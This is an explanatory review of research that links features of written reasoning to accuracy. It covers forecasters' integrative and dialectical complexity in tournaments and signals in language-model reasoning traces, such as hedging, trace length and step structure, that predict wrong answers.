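Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) looked for signs of skill in the wording of forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. According to Karvetski and colleagues' summary of the results, better forecasters used more tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and wrote more about the past than about the present or future. They also quoted outside sources more often and used more first-person than third-person pronouns.

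Karvetski and colleagues replicated only some of these findings. In the 2019 tournament, tentative words and a focus on the past were associated with accuracy, but quotations and the first-person singular were not. In the Good Judgment data, quotations, first-person pronouns and a focus on the past were all associated with accuracy, while tentative words had a correlation of only .03, which was not statistically significant.

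Counting hedges is a poor way to measure dialectical complexity. The Good Judgment Project's training in probability made forecasters more accurate, yet trained forecasters used fewer tentative words in explanations of the same length. A forecaster who has worked out that an event happens in about one year out of ten can write "10%" and has less need to write "perhaps".

### Length, effort, selection and teams

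Complexity might predict accuracy only because careful people write more. In the 2019 data, word count correlated above .70 with each of AutoIC's complexity scores. Karvetski and colleagues found that dialectical complexity, integrative complexity and comparison classes correlated with accuracy more strongly than word count did in both studies, but elaborative complexity did not in either.

A partial correlation goes further, by estimating the relationship among people who write equally long explanations. If the correlation between length and dialectical complexity is exactly .70, the result is:

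(.20 − .12 × .70) / √((1 − .12²)(1 − .70²)) = .16

The same calculation for elaborative complexity gives .04. If length and complexity correlated above .70, the dialectical figure would be higher and the elaborative one lower. Length therefore explains most of what elaborative complexity predicts, but not most of what dialectical complexity predicts.

Effort is harder to rule out, because word count measures it poorly. Two people can each write 70 words even if one spent an hour reading the news and the other spent two minutes. In the Good Judgment data, the superforecasters, a small group the organisers picked for their accuracy in earlier years, answered 55 to 65 questions a year on average, while untrained forecasters who worked alone answered 14 to 30. The superforecasters also cited more sources, so at least part of their advantage may have come from knowing more.

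Selection and teamwork also make the .28 correlation harder to interpret, because it pools people who worked under very different conditions. Superforecasters worked in teams, and both their accuracy and the complexity of their reasoning were unusually high. Differences between the groups could produce a correlation in the pooled data even if complexity didn't predict accuracy among people working under the same conditions. The .20 correlation from the 2019 tournament is the cleaner estimate because that tournament had no teams and no superforecaster group.

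The organisers assigned ordinary forecasters to teams at random, and teamwork raised both accuracy and dialectical complexity. This is better evidence than a correlation between people, but it doesn't show that complexity improved accuracy, because teammates exchange facts as well as objections, and new facts could improve a forecast by themselves.

The people in the analysis were also unusually committed. The Good Judgment Project assigned about 2,400 forecasters to its conditions in the first year. The analysis left out the quarter who were assigned to prediction markets, and only 69 of the rest wrote enough to qualify.

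The differences in complexity were also very small. Karvetski and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts dialectical complexity from length and working conditions. For a 60-word explanation, it predicts a score of 1.70 for an untrained person working alone and 1.91 for a trained superforecaster in a team. The untrained person would reach 1.91 by writing about 35 more words. Both scores are well below 3, where differentiation becomes explicit. The tournaments mostly compare people who rarely hint at another view with people who do so slightly more often, so they provide little evidence about the integration that scores of 5 to 7 describe.

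### Sixty markers scored by language models

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, replaced word lists with a language model. They defined sixty reasoning patterns in plain English, called Explanation Quality Markers, and had GPT-4o score each as absent, partly present or clearly present. The patterns include statistical reasoning, confirmation bias and dialectical reasoning. Their preregistered main test used 55,463 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, so the data overlap heavily with those of the second 2022 study. They combined the markers into one score with a regression method that drops weak predictors, and tested it on forecasts they had not used to fit it. They did the same with 122 older text measures, including AutoIC's three scores and the 2022 classifier for comparison classes.

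| Accuracy of | Sixty markers | Older text measures |
|---|---|---|
| A single forecast | .19 | .06 |
| A forecaster over a season | .51 | .39 |

Correlations are higher for forecasters than for individual forecasts because averaging reduces the role of luck. Someone who rightly gives a 10% chance to each of ten events should expect about one of them to happen. The forecast for an event that does happen gets a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%, although the forecaster made no mistake.

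The best of the older measures, a count of negations, had a correlation of only .03 with the accuracy of a single forecast, so none of AutoIC's complexity scores can have done better. Complexity measured this way is informative about people only when it is averaged over many of their explanations. The markers do better, but a correlation of .19 is only enough to rank two forecasts correctly 56% of the time.

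The improvement may not come entirely from better reading of the text, because GPT-4o also saw the forecaster's probability, and some of the most heavily weighted markers use that probability. Agreement between the forecast and its explanation had the largest positive weight, and extreme confidence had the largest negative weight in predicting the accuracy of single forecasts. Dialectical reasoning was not among the most heavily weighted markers. The one closest to integrative complexity was simplification bias (reducing a complicated situation to a simplistic view), which had the largest negative weight in predicting forecasters' accuracy over a season.

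GPT-4o might also have memorized how questions from 2011 to 2015 turned out. To check, the researchers applied the fitted scores to a separate study whose questions were resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ends. The correlations fell only slightly, to .16 for single forecasts and .46 for forecasters, so memorization probably explains little of the result.

Using the markers also avoids human readers' mistake of favoring long explanations. In the Good Judgment data, experienced forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 explanations. Their average ratings correlated .62 with the square root of word count but only .07 with accuracy, while the markers correlated .23 with accuracy. Length had almost no relation to the accuracy of a single forecast. In the 2025 study, readers' ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the markers did (.19 against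 .16).

A forecaster's track record, when one exists, is still a better guide to their later accuracy than the markers are. Across consecutive seasons, past accuracy had an average correlation of .70 with later accuracy, compared with .55 for the markers. For single forecasts, however, the markers correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy, at .16 compared with .13 for past accuracy.

### Why weak forecasters are easier to spot

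The researchers sorted forecasters into nine equal groups, from lowest to highest marker score. Average accuracy rose by 0.24 standard deviations from the first group to the third, 0.12 from the fourth to the sixth, and 0.08 from the seventh to the ninth. For single forecasts, nearly all the improvement came in the lowest third of scores.

The 2026 study did not test why this pattern occurs. One possible reason is that the Brier score leaves more room to do badly than to do well. If the crowd gives an event a 20% chance and it doesn't happen, the crowd's score is 0.04. A perfect forecaster can beat that by only 0.04, whereas someone who said 90% does worse than the crowd by 0.77. But the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared in the 2025 study, which measured accuracy by rank, and ranks leave equal room at both ends.

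The choice of markers may partly explain why, in the 2025 study, they barely separated better forecasts from worse ones in the top third. Many of the markers describe faults, such as confirmation bias or a forecast that contradicts its own explanation. A serious fault can ruin a forecast, but many mediocre forecasts have no obvious faults. The best forecasters may also have knowledge that they never write down. Unwritten knowledge can't fully explain the result, though, because readers' ratings still separated better forecasts from worse ones in the top third. The explanations evidently contained signs of quality that the sixty markers missed.

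### When simpler reasoning does as well or better

Simple statistical models outperformed both foxes and hedgehogs in Tetlock's study of experts. Foxes scored 0.015, while models that cautiously projected recent trends in each case scored 0.035, even though that method involves no weighing of competing views. More elaborate statistical models scored 0.07. According to Overcoming Bias, these elaborate models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%.

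Encouraging people to consider more possibilities can also make their judgments less accurate. Tetlock had experts work through alternative scenarios before forecasting. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and their accuracy stayed the same. Foxes took the scenarios seriously and became less accurate, because they gave too much weight to unlikely outcomes.

Confident language is also sometimes justified. In the 2026 study, a marker called "Inevitable or Impossible" had the second-largest positive weight in predicting the accuracy of single forecasts, even though extreme confidence had a negative weight. When a question has a nearly certain answer, a long search for another side can make the forecast worse.

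The clearest evidence against complexity comes from Tetlock and Boettger's experiment with 160 students. In one task, the students predicted the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read irrelevant details, such as that Robert was cheerful and played tennis a few times a month. Half the students expected an interview about their impressions, which made them accountable.

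The irrelevant details pulled predictions towards the average grade, an error called the dilution effect. The average distance between the prediction and a typical grade of 3.0 shrank from 0.58 to 0.32 among students who were not accountable, and from 0.62 to 0.11 among those who were. With the irrelevant details, accountable students also wrote more complex impressions of Robert, averaging 2.10 compared with 1.50. Tetlock and Boettger describe the result as a form of underconfidence, whereas accountability had reduced overconfidence in the 1987 experiment. Complexity seems to explain only part of accountability's effect, since accounting for it weakened the effect without removing it. Robert was fictional, so predictions could not be checked against real grades, and the error consists in using irrelevant information.

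Accountable students made more extreme predictions than the others when the extra details were relevant and pointed the same way as Robert's study hours, so they were not just being cautious. Students who wrote more complex impressions made more moderate predictions when the details were irrelevant (a correlation of −.46), and tended to make more extreme ones when the details were relevant and supported one conclusion (.25). The second correlation was not statistically significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the first. Complex thinkers made more use of the details they read, whether or not they were relevant. For example, one student decided that Robert's cheerfulness meant he was superficial and would therefore get poor grades.

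## Which words and surface features of a trace go with wrong answers?

In the forecasting tournaments, tentative words went with slightly better forecasts or made no clear difference. In model traces, they usually go with wrong answers. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. Forecasters write about events that nobody can be sure of, so some doubt is usually appropriate. Most test questions for models have a definite answer, and a model that keeps writing "perhaps" has often failed to find it.

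This evidence comes directly from model traces, but it concerns words, length and layout, which are much simpler than differentiation and integration.

### Hedging and other signs of doubt

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two reasoning models from early 2025 whose full traces were available. The models answered 4,428 competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. The researchers measured hedging as the share of a trace's sentences that contain at least one expression from a fixed list. The list includes "might", "perhaps" and "it seems that", but also words such as "should" and "mainly", which often express no doubt.

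More hedging went with lower accuracy in all four combinations of model and test, although the result for Claude on the exam was not statistically significant. The last column below converts each correlation to an AUROC, assuming hedging rates roughly follow a bell curve.

| Model and test | Answers right | Correlation of hedging with accuracy | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | 72.5% | −.24 | 0.65 |
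| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | 69.1% | −.14 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.6% | −.10 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Humanity's Last Exam | 9.2% | −.04 | 0.54 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation is less than half as strong on the exam, but the AUROC falls only from 0.65 to 0.60. A correlation shrinks when nearly all the answers are wrong, even if hedging separates right from wrong answers almost as well.

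Some individual words were more informative than the hedging rate. When DeepSeek-R1 used "guess" on Omni-MATH, its accuracy was 0.42 times its average, or about 30% instead of 72.5%. Claude's accuracy when it used the word was about 55%, a much smaller drop. "Complexity", "stuck" and "hard" were also associated with errors for both models on both tests. No word was reliably associated with right answers. The only candidate was "so", and its apparent benefit was probably chance. Wrong answers were easier to spot than right ones, much as weak forecasters were easier to spot than strong ones.

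The 25 words most consistently tied to errors also include "four", "positions" and "combination", which don't express doubt. They may simply indicate a harder kind of problem. Words like these are common in discrete mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 got 58% of the problems right, compared with 78% in algebra.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues then tried to predict which answers were wrong. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between a yes-or-no prediction and the yes-or-no outcome. A rule that flagged any trace containing one of the five words most associated with errors scored 0.31 on Omni-MATH and 0.22 on the exam. A cut-off on the models' stated confidence scored 0.07 and 0.09. The rule's advantage is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the words using errors on these same two tests.

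The emotional tone of a trace added little information about whether its answer was correct. OpenAI's o3-mini rated each trace's most positive and most negative moments and noted which came first. Accuracy on Omni-MATH was highest when the tone stayed level or rose slightly, but tone had no visible relation to accuracy on the exam.

Both models are now old, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen so steeply that the best current models answer most of its questions correctly. The two older models did the same on Omni-MATH, where the signals worked best, so their results on the exam are a poor guide to how the signals would work on it with current models.

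### Trace length

Longer traces can go with wrong answers because a model that is stuck tends to try another approach and write more, while one that finds a solution quickly can stop. On Omni-MATH, accuracy fell by about 6% for every extra 1,000 words in DeepSeek-R1's traces and by about 3% in Claude's. On Humanity's Last Exam, length was unrelated to accuracy. When nearly every question is too hard for a model, it may write at length about all of them, so the remaining differences in length do little to predict which answers are wrong.

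Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found trace length to be a more useful signal. They tested four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5, on ten sets of questions, on which accuracy ranged from 37% to 90%. Averaged over the question sets and three ways of asking for confidence, the AUROC of trace length was within 0.02 or 0.03 of that of stated confidence. For one model, OpenThinker2, length had an average AUROC of 0.73, ranging from 0.62 on a set of graduate-level questions to 0.81 on trivia.

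The researchers also put length and stated confidence on a common scale and added them, and the sum did better than either measure alone in 110 of 120 comparisons.

Trace length predicted errors only after the models had learned to reason at length. Devic and colleagues attribute much of its predictive power to forking tokens, the points in a text where many different continuations are likely. Reasoning models often write "maybe", "wait" or "alternatively" at these points. The number of forking tokens in a trace correlated above 0.8 with its length on a typical question set, and it predicted errors about as well as length did (for OpenThinker2, the average AUROC was 0.74 for forking tokens and 0.73 for length). "Maybe" was the best single word to count on seven of the ten sets. Length and hedging therefore largely measure the same behaviour, so finding both in a trace is weaker evidence of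 an error than two independent warnings would be.

The researchers also tested two other explanations, one of which was that hard questions need more steps. They sorted 10,000 mathematics questions by GPT-4o's difficulty ratings and found that length still predicted errors among questions with the same rating. These ratings are coarse, though, and a question that GPT-4o rates as easy may be hard for another model.

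The other explanation is that GRPO, a common training method, favours long wrong answers because it divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. Devic and colleagues trained a smaller model with and without this division. In both cases, the average AUROC of length rose from 0.56 before training to about 0.59. The rise was small, but it also occurred without the division, so the division can't be the whole cause.

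### Doubt that the model checks

A model may write "perhaps it's B" and move on, or it may substitute B back into the problem to see whether it works. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tried to separate these cases with the hedge-to-verify ratio:

ratio = number of hedges / (number of checking phrases + 1)

A trace with six hedges and two checking phrases scores 6/(2 + 1) = 2, and one with six hedges and five checking phrases scores 6/(5 + 1) = 1. A trace with no hedges scores 0, regardless of how many checking phrases it contains.

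The researchers made separate word lists for each model. They asked several language models for words that express doubt or checking, then searched 90 traces from the model under test for phrases with similar meanings. This step doesn't require knowing which answers are right.

The study tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions: BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). Of 5,455 traces, 1,384 contained no hedging, and 96.1% of those led to right answers. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies about 75% for traces with at least one hedge. The share of traces with no hedging varies greatly between models.

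| Model | Text scored | Traces without hedging | Share of those with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Full trace | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 57.1% (four of seven) |

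For the last three models, the absence of hedging may partly reflect how the provider writes its summaries. The signal was still useful for Claude and Grok, but almost never available for Gemini.

Pandey and colleagues reread the 54 unhedged answers that had been marked wrong. They attributed 30 to grading errors and 16 to ambiguous questions, which left eight real mistakes and an accuracy of 99.4%. That figure is probably too high, because they did not look for mistakes among the 1,330 answers marked right. The 96.1% accuracy from the original grading is fairer to compare with other results.

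For traces that do contain hedging, they put the ratio and the model's stated confidence on a common scale and combined them. Over all the traces, the combined score averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the ratio alone, 0.75 for stated confidence, 0.74 for semantic entropy with ten sampled answers, and 0.70 for trace length. Adding length to stated confidence, as Devic and colleagues had done, gave 0.78. The two combinations did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so counting checks has no clear advantage over measuring length when stated confidence is also used.

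The researchers turned the score into a two-stage procedure, or cascade, for deciding which answers to accept.

1. Accept every answer whose trace contains no hedging. The researchers skipped this stage for Gemini, which had too few such traces.
2. Score the remaining answers on the ratio and stated confidence, and accept those at or above the average score in the 90 sample traces.
3. Set the rest aside for a person or another system to check.

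The cascade accepted 70.7% of the answers, and 89.7% of those were right, 9.2 points higher than the accuracy across all answers. Out of 100 answers, it would accept about 71, including seven wrong ones, and set aside 29 for checking, of which 12 would be wrong. It catches about three-fifths of the errors, but most of the answers it sets aside are right.

All of these tests used multiple-choice questions. Pandey and colleagues did not test open-ended answers, or models whose instructions discourage hedging.

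### How a trace develops

The measures so far count words regardless of where they occur. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACT, a scoring method that also measures how traces change from step to step. It is based on the idea that successful traces settle on a solution while unsuccessful ones wander. TRACT samples ten traces for each question and computes three groups of features.

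- **Coherence** covers how often the model asks itself questions, how many words it uses per step, and how often a step is no longer than the one before. High values count as signs of error.
- **Structure** covers whether hedging increases through the trace, whether step lengths become more irregular, and whether one of the ten traces has unusually many steps. These count as signs of error, while colons (which often introduce cases or lists) and a long, concentrated step count as good signs.
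- **Content** covers how far the ten traces differ in vocabulary at the middle and at the end, and how often a trace returns to the same name. High values again count as signs of error.

For example, suppose the last steps of two traces contain the words "area equals twelve" and "area equals nine". They share two of four distinct words, so their disagreement is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. TRACT averages this figure over all pairs of traces.

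TRACT fixes the direction and size of each feature's weight in advance. It also ignores the coherence and content groups when traces are mostly ordinary prose, where a question may be part of a careful explanation.

### Removing the final answer

A detector that seems to use the reasoning in a trace may only be comparing final answers. Zollicoffer and colleagues devised two tests for this. FORCE replaces the final answer in every trace with the correct one, and REMOVE deletes the steps that state the answer. Each trace keeps its original label of right or wrong. Suppose faulty working in a trace leads to a train arrival time of 4:10, when the correct time is 4:25. FORCE changes the last line to 4:25, and REMOVE deletes it. Both versions keep the faulty working, so a detector that uses the working should still give the trace a high risk score.

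Several existing detectors gave very different results in the two tests. RACE, which combines the consistency of the reasoning with agreement among the answers, had an AUROC of 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE for Gemma-3-27B on GPQA Diamond. A version of semantic entropy always scored 0.50 under FORCE because the test makes all ten answers identical. That score doesn't make semantic entropy less useful on unaltered answers.

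TRACT's results under REMOVE were as follows.

| Questions | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3-70B | Nemotron-30B | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking swapped objects | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Causal claims | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The results under FORCE were nearly the same in 16 of the 20 cases and differed by 0.04 to 0.08 in the other four. The signal is unstable across tasks. For example, TRACT ranked Nova Pro's mathematics answers well but did worse than guessing on its answers to the object-tracking puzzles.

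TRACT deletes answer announcements before it computes its features, so its stability across the two tests is only limited evidence. The tests rule out dependence on the announced answer, but they don't show that TRACT detects faulty reasoning. In the train example, an earlier step may still give the arrival time as 4:10. If the other nine traces end with different times, TRACT's content features could reflect that disagreement, which would make them another measure of sampling agreement. On competition mathematics, the content features alone had an average AUROC of 0.80. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

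TRACT also gives each question one score based on all ten traces, so it can't identify the best trace. It is therefore weaker evidence than the *SELFDOUBT* results about scoring a single trace.

### Clinical questions

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied medical questions rather than mathematics or puzzles. They used three features of a trace: its length, the number of questions the model asks itself, and the number of times it writes "Wait". They fitted an equation to 40% of the questions, whose answers they knew, and tested it on the rest. The AUROCs for six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, were as follows.

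| Method | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Three features of the trace | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Probability the model gave its own answer | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy, ten sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The trace features had a lower calibration error than semantic entropy (0.014 against 0.051 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, and 0.039 against 0.065 for s1.1-32B). But the comparison favours the trace features, because their equation was fitted to known answers and semantic entropy was not. Semantic entropy still had the better Brier score for both models.

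Longer traces went with wrong answers in both DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B. With the other two features held constant, more uses of "wait" went with wrong answers in DeepSeek-R1-70B but with right answers in s1.1-32B. In less common specialties, such as occupational therapy, the features still helped predict errors for DeepSeek-R1-70B but were of little use for s1.1-32B.

Other medical results are weaker. *CoRA* (2026) reports that surface wording often had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.60 on MedQA, one of the sources of the clinical questions above. A model that misremembers a fact about a drug may state it as plainly as a fact it remembers correctly.

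### Hard questions and failed attempts

Explicit doubt and long traces are the features most often linked to wrong answers across these studies. Comparing several attempts at the same question shows whether these features predict which attempts fail or only which questions are hard.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* contains the most direct comparison. Across different questions, language models were right 14 percentage points less often when their traces expressed doubt. The researchers then generated eight traces from Qwen3-4B for each of 250 mathematics problems. Among attempts at the same problem, the difference was less than one point for the reasoning version of the model and nine points for the version without reasoning training. Doubt in the reasoning version's traces therefore marked harder problems, which can help a person decide which answers to check. It did not show which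 attempts at a problem had failed, so it doesn't help in choosing among several answers to one question.

By contrast, attempts in which the reasoning version corrected itself were 27 points more likely to be right than other attempts at the same problem. GPT-4o labeled the self-corrections and had access to the correct answer, so this figure may be too high. Still, the result suggests why counts of "wait" are unreliable. The word may introduce a correction or just another change of direction in a trace that never settles on an answer.

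Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared different models' attempts at the same question and found that the features of wrong traces varied with the task. In visual puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.43 more markers such as "wait" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters than right traces of similar length. In problems about relations between things, wrong traces were more repetitive. Wrong traces were about 39% longer than right ones on questions that test intuitive reasoning. On the relational problems, right traces were about 36% longer, but each model made only five to eight errors there and a second analysis reversed the result.

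Right and wrong traces also differed in two studies that labeled each part of a trace by its function: *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) and *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025).

Several words that predict errors are also ordinary signs of differentiation. TRACT's list of hedges includes "however" and "although", the kind of word that Tetlock's foxes often used. For OpenThinker2, the count of "alternatively" was the best single-word predictor of wrong answers on two of the ten question sets. A program such as AutoIC, which gives points for phrases like "on the other hand", might therefore give higher complexity scores to traces in which a model is only struggling to find an answer.

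## Does a scale built for speeches keep its meaning on a model's trace?

A score of 3 on a speech means the speaker accepts two separate considerations or views as legitimate. If a 3 on a trace only means a model attempted a calculation twice, then we can infer little about the model from what psychologists know about people who score 3. The scale would lack measurement invariance, which requires a given score to mean the same thing in two populations or kinds of text.

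No study appears to have tested whether the scale measures the same thing in traces as in speeches, or to have checked traces' complexity scores against right and wrong answers. But researchers have coded traces for other kinds of structure, and one group applied the same codes to people and models working on the same problems.

### What changes between a speech and a trace

Coders usually score about a paragraph at a time, and the forecasters' explanations in the 2019 tournament averaged 73 words. Model traces can be around a hundred times as long. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* reports an average of 9,250 tokens per response for DeepSeek-R1 on 100 competition mathematics problems, and 12,504 for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model.

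A scorer then has to decide how to combine the paragraph scores. Suppose a trace has 40 paragraphs. Two state a trade-off and would score 5, and the other 38 are arithmetic, which a program scores 1. The mean is (2 × 5 + 38 × 1) / 40 = 1.2, close to the score of a text with no differentiation, but the maximum is 5, the same as for a text in which every paragraph states a trade-off. A coder who drew five of the 40 paragraphs at random would miss both trade-offs 76% of the time. A model may also raise one view near the start, raise a conflicting view much later, and connect the two only at the end, so that no single paragraph contains everything a 5 requires.

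Longer traces also give a scorer more chances to find what it is looking for. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* scored texts for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards from a goal. The total score had a rank correlation with length of .76 in model traces and .64 in transcripts of people thinking aloud, so the researchers adjusted every score for length. A trace's highest complexity score would need a similar adjustment.

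The questions differ too. Whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre has several dimensions, and people can reasonably disagree about it. The product of 18 and 27 has only one value, so a trace that scores 1 on such a question may have left nothing out. Mathematical reasoning can still involve differentiation, for example when a model compares the speed and reliability of two methods before choosing one, but many correct solutions don't need it.

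Training also makes traces different from speeches. Developers optimise traces largely for the correctness of the final answer, according to *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). The researchers cut traces off at various points and had weaker models continue them. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models tested, at 82%, but its partial traces ranked 11th for helping the weaker models reach the right answer. The least accurate, a small Nemotron model at 49%, ranked first. If a strong model leaves out steps that a reader would need, it may also leave out the sentence that connects two considerations, and a coder can score only what is written.

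Training can also pass on a style without the ability that went with it. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On the competition problems, it spent 13% of its tokens exploring possible approaches and 11% verifying results, compared with 9% and 10% for DeepSeek-R1. But it solved 36% of the roughly 10,600 text problems in *Cognitive Foundations*, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 84%.

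The same behaviour can even change its meaning while a single model is being trained. Devic and colleagues found that trace length became a useful sign of error only after training in reasoning. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, trained a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles and rewarded it only for right answers in the correct format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 training steps. Until about step 160, performance improved as shifts from one idea or approach to another became more common. After that, it kept improving while shifts became less common, as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

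Finally, speeches have an audience. A politician may simplify a speech to persuade voters while reasoning in more complex terms in private, and students in Tetlock and Boettger's study wrote more complex impressions when they expected an interview about them. A raw trace that the provider hides has no reader to persuade, so in that respect it is a cleaner sample of reasoning than a speech. But some companies show their customers traces or summaries, and *Explaining Too Much?* (2026) describes reasoning traces as "user-facing interface artifacts". Scores might therefore not be comparable even between hidden and displayed traces.

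### A retried multiplication and a weighed decision

To see how a dictionary program could go wrong, consider a much simpler version of AutoIC. It starts each passage at 1, adds a point for "but wait" and a point for "alternatively", and stops at 3. Here is an invented passage from a trace about a multiplication:

> 18 × 27 is 18 × 20 plus 18 × 7, so 360 + 116 = 476. But wait, 18 × 7 is 126, so the total is 486. Alternatively, 20 × 27 is 540, and taking away 2 × 27 = 54 gives 486.

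The next passage comes from an invented trace about whether a town should close a bridge to cars:

Shopkeepers want the bridge open because their customers drive in, while parents want it closed because their children cross it on the way to school. The children cross before nine and the shops are busiest at midday, so closing the bridge from eight to nine would protect the children with little effect on the shops.

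| Passage | Simplified program | Probable expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 3 | 1, or unscorable |
| Bridge | 1 | 5 |

The program ranks the two passages in the wrong order. In the multiplication passage, the model corrects a slip and then confirms the result by another method. It never treats 476 as a view worth keeping, and the two methods give the same answer. In the bridge passage, the model accepts two conflicting demands as legitimate, explains how they are related by their timing, and chooses a policy based on that relation. It uses none of the words on the program's list.

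Replacing the word list with a language model may not solve the problem, because the coding instructions can contain the same confusion. Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro count "conflicts of perspectives" in traces. Their definition covers disagreement, correction and tension, and their examples include "Wait, that can't be right", so the multiplication passage would count as a conflict. In one of their annotated chemistry traces, Gemini counted a conflict where DeepSeek-R1 was only correcting itself about whether a molecule was aromatic.

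Coders could avoid this by checking whether both alternatives still matter at the end of the passage. The shopkeepers' and parents' needs both affect the final choice of hours, whereas the model has discarded 476.

### The same codes on people and models

*Cognitive Foundations* offers the most direct evidence on whether a measure of reasoning works the same way for people and models. The study used 30 new problems that need no specialist knowledge: ten story problems in mathematics or science, ten that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten case analyses with competing interests. It collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud and 450 model traces, one per problem from each of 15 models. GPT-4.1 then scored each element of reasoning as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2).

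The table shows how much higher the average score was in traces with right answers than in traces with wrong ones, after adjusting for length.

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | +0.79 | +0.17 |
| Verification (checking a step) | +0.24 | +0.58 |
| Evaluation (judging overall progress) | +0.13 | +0.60 |
| Self-awareness (judging one's own knowledge or ability) | −0.06 | +0.33 |
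| Decomposition and integration | +0.45 | +0.49 |
| Network organisation (linking concepts in several ways) | −0.13 | −0.18 |

Much of the pattern carries over from people to models, with a correlation of .62 between the two sets of differences across all 28 elements. The most important exception is logical coherence. People who got a problem wrong often contradicted themselves or lost track of their reasoning, while models that got it wrong usually stayed coherent. The researchers suggest that language models may produce locally consistent text by default, so a trace can read well even when the reasoning has failed.

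That doesn't prove that coherence means something different in models, since a wrong trace may be coherent but start from a false belief. Either way, a coherence cut-off that worked on people would miss most of the models' mistakes.

The comparison has three weaknesses. People spoke while models wrote, and speakers tend to leave out steps they find easy. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the answers were right, so any preference it has for a particular style could affect both sets of scores. And the 15 models differ greatly in ability. If the stronger ones verify more, verification would correlate with correct answers in the pooled traces even if it didn't help predict which of a given model's answers were correct.

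### Better reasoners and better answers

This last problem also helps explain why the human and model results seem to conflict. Better forecasters used more tentative wording in the 2019 tournament, and the Good Judgment data showed no clear relationship between tentative wording and accuracy, but models' hedged answers are usually more likely to be wrong. The human studies averaged each person's explanations and compared people with one another, while the model studies compared answers given by the same model.

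Suppose Carla and Dan each answer 100 questions. Carla knows more and is also quicker to notice what she doesn't know, so she hedges more often.

| | Right when hedging | Right when not hedging | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 60 of 80 (75%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 79% |
| Dan | 10 of 20 (50%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 66% |

The person who hedges more is right more often, even though each person's hedged answers are right 20 percentage points less often than their other answers. Pooling all 200 answers shrinks the gap to five points, with 70% of the hedged answers right and 75% of the others, because the difference in accuracy between the two people hides most of the difference between each person's hedged and other answers.

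A small change to Dan's numbers reproduces the Good Judgment result. If he were right on 12 of his 20 hedged answers and 67 of the other 80, he would also score 79% overall. Hedging would then not indicate which of the two was the better reasoner, but it would still identify each one's weaker answers.

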